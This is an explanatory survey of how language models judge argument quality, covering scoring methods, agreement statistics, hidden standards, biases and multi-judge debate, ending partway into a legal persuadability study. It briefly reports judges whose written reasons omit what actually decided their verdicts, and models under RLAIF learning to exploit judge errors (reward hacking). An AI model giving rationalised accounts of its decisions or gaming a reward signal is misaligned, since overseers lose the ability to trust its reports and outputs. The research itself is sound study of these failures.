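# How language models judge argument quality: unstated standards, biases and self-improvement

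## What a model judge does when it assesses an argument

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to respond to the text it is given. A model judge is a language model used to evaluate existing text. When that text is an argument (a conclusion and the reasons given for it), the judge either scores it or picks the better of two. Researchers first used model judges as a cheap substitute for human raters when testing other models. The practice has since spread, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists proposals to have such judges referee scientific papers, grade student assignments, flag hate speech and assess submissions in hiring.

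Each of these verdicts rests on some standard of what makes one argument better than another. The judge's instructions provide part of that standard, and the rest comes from the model and has to be identified through experiments.

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge receives a prompt that contains the question, one or more arguments, and instructions. The instructions usually include a rubric (a list of criteria). The judge returns a verdict, sometimes with a written explanation.

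In pointwise judging, the model judge scores one argument on a scale. *BenGER* (2026), a test of AI systems on German legal reasoning, uses this method. Its judge gets an exam task, a reference solution and the answer to be graded, with no indication of who or what wrote the answer. It scores the answer on ten dimensions, from the correctness of the result down to terminology and organisation.

In pairwise judging the model sees two arguments on the same question and chooses. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 models compare arguments on one quality at a time and reply with "A", "B" or "Tie" and nothing else. To get from thousands of such choices to a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every argument *i* a positive strength γᵢ and sets

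P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded choices and ranks the arguments by strength.

A model's judgment can depend on whether it scores texts one at a time or chooses between two. A score depends on how the judge uses the scale, which small changes in the instructions can alter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark answers to questions as right or wrong. Detailed prompts cut the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy much. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) puts the noise in pointwise benchmark scores at 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median improvement that developers report is 0.28 points. Pairwise choices avoid the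 scale, but the order of the two texts can decide the outcome by itself, so careful experimenters run each pair in both orders. A judge can also give one answer the higher score and then choose the other in a pairwise comparison. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats the rate at which scores and choices match as a test of the judge.

A judge with a rubric can score the criteria one at a time or read the whole rubric at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores them one at a time in its main runs to limit halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others. Human raters are prone to halo effects, and model judges show related ones.

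### Quality, persuasiveness and truth

In an invented case, a town museum has started charging for admission, and the council wants to know whether fewer people now visit. Fewer people do visit, and three residents write in.

Anna writes that visits have fallen, because her cousin has stopped going. Boris writes that visits have risen, because the counter at the door recorded 41,000 in the last free year and 43,000 in the first paid one, with the same opening hours. He has no way of knowing that the counter developed a fault and now counts many visitors twice. Clara also writes that visits have risen. Her description of children queuing on a Saturday morning is good enough to convince most of the council.

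Anna's conclusion is true, but her reason gives it almost no support. Boris makes the best argument of the three, but his conclusion is false. Clara's letter is the most persuasive, though one Saturday is poor evidence about a year. A judge should pick Boris if its task is to find the best argument, Anna if its task is to find the correct answer and it can discover the fault, and Clara if its task is to predict the council's vote. A prompt that asks only for the "better" letter doesn't specify which task the judge has.

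Argument quality is how good an argument is by criteria of logic, rhetoric and dialectic, whether or not its conclusion is true. Persuasiveness is how far the argument moves a particular judge or reader toward the conclusion, so it can only be measured for a specified reader. Truth is a property of the conclusion alone. The three often go together, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, describes good arguments as ones that tend towards truth. But they don't always go together. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, give the example of fake news, where an argument from wrong premises can be low in quality and still succeed if people believe it.

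When a question has a known answer, experimenters can measure persuasiveness separately from truth. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports on 14 judges that accepted or rejected candidate answers. The judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often on average when the answers came with a plain, plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade had no larger effect, at 12.5 points. Judges also accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" without an explanation once a plausible one was added, compared with 10% when the added text did not support the answer. The appearance of reasons therefore accounted for most of the effect, and persuasive writing added nothing on average. Moral and political questions have no answer key, so this kind of experiment is impossible for them, and researchers can measure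 only quality and persuasiveness.

### The fifteen dimensions

Most research in this field uses the taxonomy of argument quality that Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues proposed in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017). They surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onward and sorted the criteria they found under logic, rhetoric and dialectic (the study of how argument resolves disagreement). The taxonomy's fifteen dimensions are overall quality and, for each of these three categories, one main dimension with several narrower ones beneath it. "Local" dimensions concern a single argument and its premises, while "global" ones concern the whole text's role in a discussion.

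| Aspect | Dimension | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises |
| | Local acceptability | Each premise rationally deserves belief |
| | Local relevance | Each premise counts for or against the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | The premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion |
| Rhetoric | Effectiveness | The text persuades its audience, or strengthens existing agreement |
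| | Credibility | The author comes across as worthy of trust |
| | Emotional appeal | The feelings it arouses open the audience to the argument |
| | Clarity | Correct, unambiguous language without needless complexity or digression |
| | Appropriateness | Language in proportion to the issue, in support of trust and feeling |
| | Arrangement | Issue, arguments and conclusion in the right order |
| Dialectic | Reasonableness | The text helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept |
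| | Global acceptability | The audience accepts both the arguments and the way the author puts them |
| | Global relevance | The text helps people reach a final conclusion |
| | Global sufficiency | The text rebuts the objections one could foresee |
| All three | Overall quality | A single judgment of the whole |

Logicians require a sound argument to have true premises. Wachsmuth and colleagues follow later theorists in asking only that a premise be rationally worthy of belief, since its truth is often unclear. By this test Boris's figures are acceptable, though they are wrong. But someone has to decide what deserves belief. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of an argument that the death penalty violates an inalienable right to life which even murderers have. The logic looks sound, but some readers will not accept that murderers have this right, especially when they have a particular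 crime in mind. A model judge has to settle such questions too, and its prior beliefs can affect the score without breaking any instruction.

Effectiveness raises a different difficulty because it makes persuasion part of quality. A rater who scores it is guessing how well an argument would persuade an audience. That guess may be wrong, since actual persuasiveness can be seen only in what readers believe afterwards.

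Three expert annotators applied the scheme, on a scale from 1 to 3, to 320 texts from online debate portals, and all three considered 304 of them to be arguments. Overall quality correlated strongly with reasonableness (0.86), cogency (0.84) and effectiveness (0.81), but only weakly with emotional appeal (0.30). Cogency and effectiveness also correlated with each other (0.81). This may be because logical arguments persuade, or because raters find it hard to call an argument persuasive once they have judged it illogical; the correlation alone doesn't show which. Global sufficiency was the hardest criterion to meet, with only one text getting the top score from a majority of annotators, because people on debate portals rarely answer the other side's objections.

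The taxonomy now appears in judges' prompts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) turned the fifteen dimensions into questions and told their judge to reason through all of them for each pair of arguments. The judge then returns four verdicts, on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. The prompt forbids any justification and does not specify how much each dimension counts toward the overall verdict.

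### Stated and revealed criteria

That gap is common, and it is one reason a judge can have an implicit standard, meaning criteria that its verdicts reveal whether or not its instructions or explanations state them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about how to get to campus. One reply names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. The other is short and recommends a single option. The rubric has four criteria, and each reply meets two of them. If the criteria that favour the first reply weigh 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

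Let *x* be the list of differences between two replies' scores on each criterion, and let *w* be the weights given to those criteria. The rubric supports a winner only if the weighted sum *w·x* is positive for every *w* the rubric permits, or negative for every such *w*. A judge that names a winner in any other case has added an assumption that isn't in the rubric.

To check whether judges do this, Pan and colleagues removed the texts and gave the judges only the result on each criterion, so they had no text to misread. They instructed the judges to declare a case undecided when the criteria conflicted, and not to go by the majority of criteria. Six models, with step-by-step reasoning absent or switched off, judged every clear-cut case correctly, but they still named a winner in between 9% and 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 cases where a judge named the same winner after the experimenters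 swapped the order, it had followed the banned majority rule.

Reasoning nearly eliminates this fault. Models that reasoned first broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning does not make up for a rubric that fails to say how to trade one criterion off against another. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, judged real replies under a rubric with no rule for conflicts. It named a winner in 176 of 400 conflict trials, and in 119 of those it did so without hinting at the premise that decided the result.

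Model judges often disagree because they give different weight to the same qualities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 21 judges on some 50,000 pairs of responses and separately asked them which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail or clarity. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, they found that judges who picked different winners still agreed on the attributes 85.9% of the time. One pair of home-workout plans split the remaining 19 judges 8 to 11, yet all 19 found the same plan more specific. Cao and colleagues then used the verdicts to estimate how much weight each judge gave each attribute. By these estimates, Google's Gemma-4-31B put following instructions above correctness, and its predecessor Gemma-3-27B put empathy above correctness. Different weights don't explain every dispute, though. Judges who chose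 different winners agreed on which final answer was more correct in only 66.0% of comparisons, so some disagreed about facts.

A judge's overall verdict may even depart from its own scores on individual criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had judges score responses on five criteria and then give an overall verdict, and calculated how much of the verdict the scores could account for. The unexplained share ran from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning off. Some of that share may be noise rather than a hidden standard, and some may come from weights that varied from question to question, since the prompt invited the judges to reconsider the weights for each domain. The models tested are also old by now.

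The reasons a judge gives may not describe what determined its choice. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to pairs of responses, dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. On pairs of creative writing, the swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first response by 71 percentage points, yet its written reasons never mentioned a date. Qwen3-235B, judging factual answers, mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, and the labels still shifted its choices by 32 points. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls such explanations rationalised, meaning that they convince a human reader but cite features that did not cause the decision. The instructions given to a judge don't reliably show how it decides either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues told their judge to disregard length, and it still favoured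 longer answers.

### Grades, debates and rewards

Implicit standards in grading are primarily a fairness problem, because students cannot meet a criterion that no one has announced. Scientists face the same problem when AI reviews their papers. Feuer and colleagues note that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI reviewer to its panels.

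Debate gives the judge a harder job. Two debaters, usually models, each defend an assigned position, and a judge reads the exchange and decides between them. The judge may know much less about the subject than the debaters do, but researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's errors. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned side, right or wrong, and the judge must decide without hearing an opponent. Debate formats vary. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and the judge rules. Each turn can be up to 150 words long, and the judge cannot see the debaters' private reasoning.

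Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) means training a model with rewards that a model judge gives. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores or compares them, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Over many rounds, any regularity in the verdicts, written down or not, shapes the model's behaviour. If the judge makes systematic errors, the model can learn to exploit them and get higher scores without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the same model to write and judge the answers. It wrote eight answers to each moral dilemma and judged all 28 pairs in both orders, for a total of 56 judgments per prompt. Only the verdict on overall quality counted toward the reward.

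## Measuring a judge's standard and comparing it with human judgment

A model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, so researchers try to find out what that is before they rely on the judge. They usually compare its verdicts with those of people who read the same arguments. High agreement shows that the judge tends to reach the same verdicts as those people on those arguments, though possibly for different reasons. Researchers look for the judge's reasons by editing one feature of an argument to see whether the verdict changes, or by recording many features of many arguments and calculating which ones correlate with winning.

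### From choices to strengths

The Bradley–Terry strengths γ, which turn pairwise choices into a ranking, are easier to read as logarithms, *s* = ln γ. The formula then becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)), so *i*'s lead over *j* is sᵢ − sⱼ = ln [P / (1 − P)].

An argument that wins 75% of its comparisons with a rival has odds of 3 to 1, and its lead is the natural log of those odds, ln 3, or about 1.1. An argument that wins half the time has a lead of 0. Leads add up, so if A leads B by 1.1 and B leads C by 1.1, then A leads C by 2.2 and should beat it nine times in ten. Researchers can therefore rank arguments that the judge never compared directly. This method assumes that the judge's preferences fit a single scale. If a judge prefers A to B for its evidence, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its length, no such scale exists, but the method still produces a ranking.

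Ties need a rule. Ocampo and colleagues count a tie as one win for each side. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues use a variant by Rao and Kupper, with an extra number ν greater than 1:

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + ν·e^sⱼ).

If ν were 1.5, two equally strong arguments would each win 40% of the time and tie the remaining 20%. The best-fitting strength of an argument that never loses is infinite, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues add a mild assumption that pulls all strengths toward the middle.

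The strengths reflect the preferences of whoever made the choices. To compare a judge with people, researchers fit one set of strengths to the judge's choices and another to the people's, then check how closely the two rankings match.

### Measures of agreement

Two raters can often give the same verdict by chance. If each calls 90% of arguments good without reading them, they will agree about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each call 90% of arguments good and agree on 85% of them, their kappa is only 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, works with any number of raters, and can count small differences in ratings as smaller disagreements than large ones.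 Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the arguments, regardless of the scores they give.

A judge that scores every argument one point lower than people do has a perfect rank correlation with them, but may never give the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 36 of 54 judges had scores that correlated with human scores at 0.80 or more. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a test that used kappa to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

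When models judge debates, their raw agreement with people can be much higher than their agreement corrected for chance. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Five professional annotators, who didn't know that some of the debaters were models, scored the arguments on criteria such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether they strengthened the thesis. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1, all now old models, scored the arguments on the same criteria. They matched the human label up to 81% of the time on a single criterion, but much of the raw agreement came from repeating the most common label. Their kappa with the human labels never rose above 0.6, and no model averaged more than about 0.3. The annotators' kappa with one another on these criteria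 was 0.86.

People and models also choose winners differently. The annotators called 24% of the debates a draw, while the models did so in at most 4%. The winner was the debater whose arguments had the higher total score in 73% of human verdicts, compared with an average of 55% for the models and 35% for DeepSeek R1. But the annotators agreed with one another much less about winners (κ = 0.41) than about arguments, so there was no firm human standard to compare the models' verdicts with.

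Published kappas sometimes need checking too. The best of the 12 models that Ocampo and colleagues tested, Llama-70B, reached a kappa of 0.49 with crowdworkers' choices, which would normally count as moderate agreement. But in the same results, a program that picks at random gets 0.29, and one that always answers "A" averages about 0.43. By the standard definition, a program that always gives the same answer must get exactly 0, so these figures aren't on the usual scale. Llama-70B matched the crowdworkers on 53% of pairs, slightly more than the 47% for the program that always answers "A".

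The rankings better separate Llama-70B from a judge that always answers "A". Llama-70B's ranking of the 1,271 arguments had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, compared with 0.12 for always answering "A". Mistral-22B had a reported kappa of 0.38, but its ranking was slightly negatively correlated with the human one. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. All 12 models are older open-weight models.

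### Two Gemma judges on 15,000 pairs

In a larger and more recent test, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues examined whether a small judge was good enough to train with. They compared Gemma-4 4B, which they later trained on its own verdicts, with the much larger Gemma-4 31B.

The arguments come from IBM-ArgQ-30k, a public collection with quality ratings from crowdworkers. Each argument has a score between 0 and 1, the weighted share of raters who approved of it. In a pair, the argument with the higher score is the human winner, and the gap between the scores measures how strongly people preferred it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs on each of 15 topics and showed every pair to each judge in both orders. A pair is resolved if the judge picks the same argument both times. Otherwise the judge has either declared a tie or changed its preference with the order, which is called a presentation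 flip.

| | Gemma-4 4B | Gemma-4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the human winner (resolved pairs) | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| The same, where the human gap is at most 0.25 | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| The same, where the human gap is above 0.75 | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Pairs left unresolved | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Presentation flips, gap at most 0.25 | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Presentation flips, gap above 0.75 | 22.7% | 2.6% |

Both judges do little better than chance on close pairs, but this is not a serious failing because people barely preferred one argument to the other. On clear pairs, both judges are right more than 90% of the time.

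The two judges differ more than they appear to in the first row, because each judge's accuracy there covers only the pairs it resolved. The small judge fails to resolve a third of the pairs, and close pairs are more likely to be among them. Over all 15,000 pairs, the small judge consistently picks the winner people chose in about 52%, and the large judge does so in about 72%. The small judge still flips on more than a fifth of the pairs where people had a strong preference, so the difficulty of the comparison can't fully explain the flips. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues attribute them to the model's limited capacity.

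They also tested the large judge on the debate-portal texts that three experts had rated for Wachsmuth and colleagues. Its Kendall correlations with the three experts were 0.47, 0.45 and 0.45. The experts' correlations with one another ranged from 0.43 to 0.55, so the judge agreed with each expert about as much as the experts agreed with one another.

The small judge's verdicts on human writing didn't predict which aspect of quality would dominate when it judged its own model's writing. On the crowd-rated arguments, its overall verdict matched its separate verdict on rhetoric in 93.7% of the pairs it had decided overall, and its verdict on logic in only 82.4%. The large judge's overall verdict matched logic more often (98.6%) than rhetoric (88.7%). When the small judge assessed its own model's answers during training, though, its overall preference followed dialectic most closely (a rank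 correlation of 0.94), then logic (0.68), then rhetoric (0.53).

### Agreement by dimension

The same expert-rated texts show where a model disagrees with the experts. In *ConQRet*, Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2024) gave GPT-4o the definitions of all fifteen dimensions in one prompt and asked it for a rating on each. The order of the dimensions in the prompt changed the ratings considerably, so they averaged the ratings from three different orders. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the experts and the model, and between the experts and crowdworkers from earlier work.

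| Dimension | Crowdworkers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Local acceptability | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Local relevance | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Effectiveness | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Credibility | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Clarity | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Appropriateness | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Arrangement | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Reasonableness | 0.33 | 0.47 |
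| Global acceptability | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Global relevance | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Global sufficiency | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o's advantage over the crowd is largest on the two sufficiency dimensions, which ask whether the premises are enough and whether the text answers objections. These questions are technical, and a model that follows the definitions closely may apply them more as an expert would. The crowd is closer to the experts on clarity, arrangement and global relevance. These results are for a 2024 model, and the older GPT-3.5 reached only 0.16 on overall quality with one ordering and 0.35 with the average of three. The texts and ratings have been public since 2017, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

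Long arguments were harder to judge. Dhole and colleagues built a second collection from ProCon.org, a site with expert-written cases for and against controversial proposals, and included the web pages those cases cite. With a single prompt, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters reached an alpha of only 0.18. Alpha rose to 0.43 when the model also had to assess how relevant each source was and how far the argument relied on the sources. Taking the majority vote of three runs raised it to 0.46.

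Judging a whole speech is harder still, because the judge has to weigh the arguments, organisation and style together. A 2025 benchmark uses over 600 debate speeches, each rated by many people. Larger models came close to individual people's ratings in some respects, but their overall judging behaviour differed substantially from people's. Both results can hold because a judge's ratings can correlate with a person's about as well as another person's would, even if the judge uses the scale quite differently. The models tested were older than today's.

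### When people disagree among themselves

All of these figures depend on which people the researchers asked. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers' average ratings were statistically reliable, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain the gap, and the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. Using a judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The two groups seem to have rated different things, and no judge could agree well with both.

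The same problem is worse when judging arguments than when judging summaries. In an example from Wachsmuth and colleagues, careful readers disagree over a premise about the inviolable right to life.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires a judge to reach a kappa above 0.6 and at least 80% raw agreement with human raters. The professional annotators who picked the winners of de Wynter and Yuan's debates had a kappa of 0.41, so they would fail that test. A common alternative is to treat the agreement among people as the ceiling. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) does this, arguing that a judge can't be expected to agree with raters more than they agree with each other.

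The correlation between individual raters is too low a ceiling for a judge's correlation with their consensus. Suppose three raters correlate with one another at 0.5 because half the variance in each one's scores is shared judgment and half is personal noise. A judge that captured the shared part exactly would correlate with any one rater at about 0.71, and with the average of the three at about 0.87, since averaging cancels much of the noise. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* compares the judge with the raters' consensus but compares the raters with one another individually. This favors the judge, which can pass the ceiling while capturing less of the shared judgment than a fourth person would.

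A fair comparison leaves one person out and measures both that person and the judge against the others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) does this for answers to questions about culture. On answer quality, judges scored above the human level when they were compared with the average of three people. When the judges and the person left out were compared with the same remaining raters, the average judge fell slightly below the human level, though the best judge stayed above it. On two more subjective rubrics, even the best judge was well below the human level. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement among people for answer quality, but only 58% and 66% for the subjective rubrics, with the same answers, judges and raters throughout. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a related effect for texts about software, where pooling the labels of people who disagree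 often makes judges appear to match or surpass them.

An average also hides which side a judge takes when examiners disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded essays from the Thai bar examination. Everyone agreed on 12 of the 15 grading decisions. On the other three, one examiner gave clearly different marks from the other two, and 22 of the 26 models sided with the pair. Two of the remaining models correlated well with the lone examiner overall, but only because of the 12 uncontested decisions. Three contested decisions are very few, but if other disputes look like this, replacing a mixed panel of examiners with models would remove the minority view, and the agreement figures would not show the loss.

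When human ratings are scarce, researchers sometimes use agreement among models instead. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), an entry in a competition on argumentation, used several model judges to assess debates in which models could look up evidence. The judges often agreed strongly, but part of that agreement was linked to whether they came from the same developer and so shared much of their training. Accuracy estimates based on the consensus did not reliably match the competition's official scores, and the gap was widest on the criterion of avoiding false or unsupported claims. Judges with similar training can make the same mistake, so treating their judgments as independent evidence gives too much confidence.

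### Judges that confer

When several judges disagree about a case, they could discuss it. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussion brings their scores closer to human scores. It used 600 Korean essays, which two trained people had marked for content, organisation and expression, and 700 news summaries, which three people had rated.

In the main arrangement, a model plays two judges, one strict and one lenient. The strict judge is told to assume that the essay has flaws and to give no more than 3 out of 5 without specific evidence of merit. Both judges score the text independently, then read each other's scores and reasons and revise, for four rounds. The final score is the average of the two. Song and colleagues compared this with a single neutral judge and with three versions that each changed one element: two neutral judges conferring, a strict judge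 alone, and the strict and lenient pair reading each other's reasons without the scores. The error in the table is the root-mean-square distance from the human score on the five-point scale, so lower is better. All figures are averages over six fairly small models.

| Arrangement | Essays: error | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
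| Two neutral judges conferring | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient conferring | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| The same, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

The single judge did best on every measure. People gave the essays an average of 3.49, compared with 3.35 from the single judge, 2.90 from the conferring pair and 2.73 from the strict judge. The pair's score was well below the midpoint of the scores its two judges gave when working alone, even though the lenient judge should have balanced the strict one. Song and colleagues blame the strict role for the pair's weaker results. Hiding the scores made the results worse, which counts against the idea that the judges were merely anchoring on each other's numbers.

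This explanation holds up for the size of the error but less well for the ranking of the essays. A strict judge working alone ranks them almost as well as a neutral one (0.499 against 0.504), because it marks everything down by a similar amount. Two neutral judges who confer drop to 0.451, so most of the damage to the essay ranking seems to come from conferring itself. On summaries, two neutral judges lose very little by conferring, and the roles do more of the harm.

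Giving the two roles to different models didn't help. The best mixed pair had an error of 0.639 on the essays, while Gemma-3 27B alone had 0.528.

Other results are more favourable to discussion among judges. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, argue that majority voting can fail even when some judges have the right answer, and that discussion lets those judges correct the rest. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2026) reports that structured debate improved agreement with people on three general benchmarks of chatbot answers. But *CLIN* (2026) found almost no difference between discussion and majority voting when Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude judged the creativity of short Persian literary texts.

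The kind of task may explain much of this. When an answer contains an error that can be checked, one judge can point to it and give the others a reason to change their minds. Judges discussing an essay's organisation have no such clear error to point to, so the judge with the firmer instructions may prevail. Song and colleagues tested one pair of roles on small models, so larger models with other roles might do better. For scoring essays and arguments, though, the evidence so far gives little reason to add a discussion between judges.

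### Which features a judge rewards

Agreement rates don't show why a judge prefers one argument to another, and counting how often arguments with a given feature win can be misleading. In the invented museum example, suppose that hundreds of residents write to the council. Careful writers quote a figure in 80% of their letters and careless writers in 20%. The judge ignores figures and always picks the careful writer's letter. If each pair has one letter from each kind of writer, only the careful writer quotes a figure in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), and only the careless writer does in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). So when exactly one letter quotes a figure, that letter wins 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time, even though the judge doesn't reward figures.

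The same problem appears in real data. De Wynter and Yuan's model judges chose the second debater in 62% of debates, while people did so in 37%. When a person debated a model, the model went second, so the judges may have favoured the model's writing, the second position, or both.

Regression is one way out. It makes an argument's Bradley–Terry strength a weighted sum of its features,

sᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + …,

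and estimates all the weights together, so that each β describes the effect of one feature with the others held constant. A weight of 0.5 means that one more unit of the feature multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.5, about 1.65, which turns an even contest into a 62% chance. If the museum's researchers had measured both care and figures, the weight for figures would come out near zero. If they had measured only figures, the regression would be as wrong as the raw count.

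The quality of the argument is usually the missing feature, so some researchers add human ratings of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) used such ratings to test whether judges prefer answers from their own model family for reasons other than quality. If quality explained the preference, adding the ratings should have reduced the weight for belonging to the same family. On 248 pairs where human raters had reached a consensus, the weight was 0.370 without the ratings and 0.382 with them. However, the raters reached a consensus on only 266 of 400 pairs, and a noisy measure of quality removes only part of quality's influence.

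It is also hard to separate the effects of two features that nearly always rise together, because few answers are high in one and low in the other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured 101 linguistic features in the answers of the model they trained and related each one to the reward. "Must", "should" and similar words had the strongest positive association. These words also tend to appear in longer answers, and the judge favoured longer answers until the researchers subtracted a penalty for length. Testing 101 features at the usual 5% threshold would also produce about five false positives, so the team corrected for multiple tests.

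A program can count words, but measuring a feature such as "detail" or "clarity" requires a reader, often another model. Cao and colleagues found that when judges read each pair only once, they agreed on which response had more of an attribute about as often (76.5%) as they agreed on the winner (76.7%). Counting only the attributes on which both judges had reached a stable answer raised agreement to about 91%. Attribute labels from a single reading are therefore very noisy, which tends to make a feature's weight look smaller than it is.

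Controlled edits avoid most of these problems. The experimenter changes one feature of an argument and gives the judge both versions. Everything else is the same, so it can't explain a difference in the verdict. The cleanest edits leave the text unchanged, as when Marioriyad and colleagues swapped invented dates between two responses. Editing the content is harder. Adding a figure to Boris's letter also makes it longer and more specific, and may give it a better reason. A second edit can separate these effects, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead.

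Edits can also test whether a judge's scores respond to flaws that should affect them. Dhole and colleagues took expert-written arguments and replaced some sentences with ones that contradicted the cited sources. Replacing 5 or 20 sentences in arguments averaging 32 sentences generally lowered the scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the researchers added versions with 2 and 10 false sentences, the scores no longer reliably distinguished between the levels. Both models date from 2024, but the same test would work equally well on current models. It also needs no human ratings, because making more of an argument's sentences false should never raise its score.

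An edit shows that a feature can change the verdict, but a large effect isn't necessarily a fault. A judge *should* prefer the letter whose figure supports its conclusion. An edit also doesn't show how often the feature decides real cases, where most pairs differ in many ways at once and a small preference rarely changes the verdict. To find that out, researchers have to go back to the verdicts on unedited arguments and use the edits to decide which correlations to believe.

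## Length, number of points, authority and kind of argument

For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis collected 15 appeal court decisions in which the judges were split. Competent experts had reached opposite conclusions from the same facts and arguments, so a language model deciding one of these cases has no agreed answer to find, and the way each side argues could easily tip its verdict. Suttle and Lillis measured how much the model's verdict depends on the advocates, then looked for the features that made some arguments win.

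### Measuring persuadability

Five cases came from US federal appeal courts, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote ten arguments for each side of every case, with a 300-word limit per argument. The four models wrote 1,200 arguments in total.

The judges were 20 configurations of 2025 models, often the same model at different reasoning levels. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, each by a different advocate. It then named the party that a court in that country should find for.

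Chance decided which advocate argued for which party. An advocate should therefore win about half its trials before a judge that ignores the arguments, however strong or weak the parties' cases are. Suttle and Lillis measure how far the results depart from that even split:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, p is 50/200, or 0.25. The stronger advocate has won 25 percentage points more often than an even split would give it. The measure runs from 0, when the two do equally well, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. A judge's overall score adds up the differences for all six pairs of advocates and divides by twice the total number of trials.

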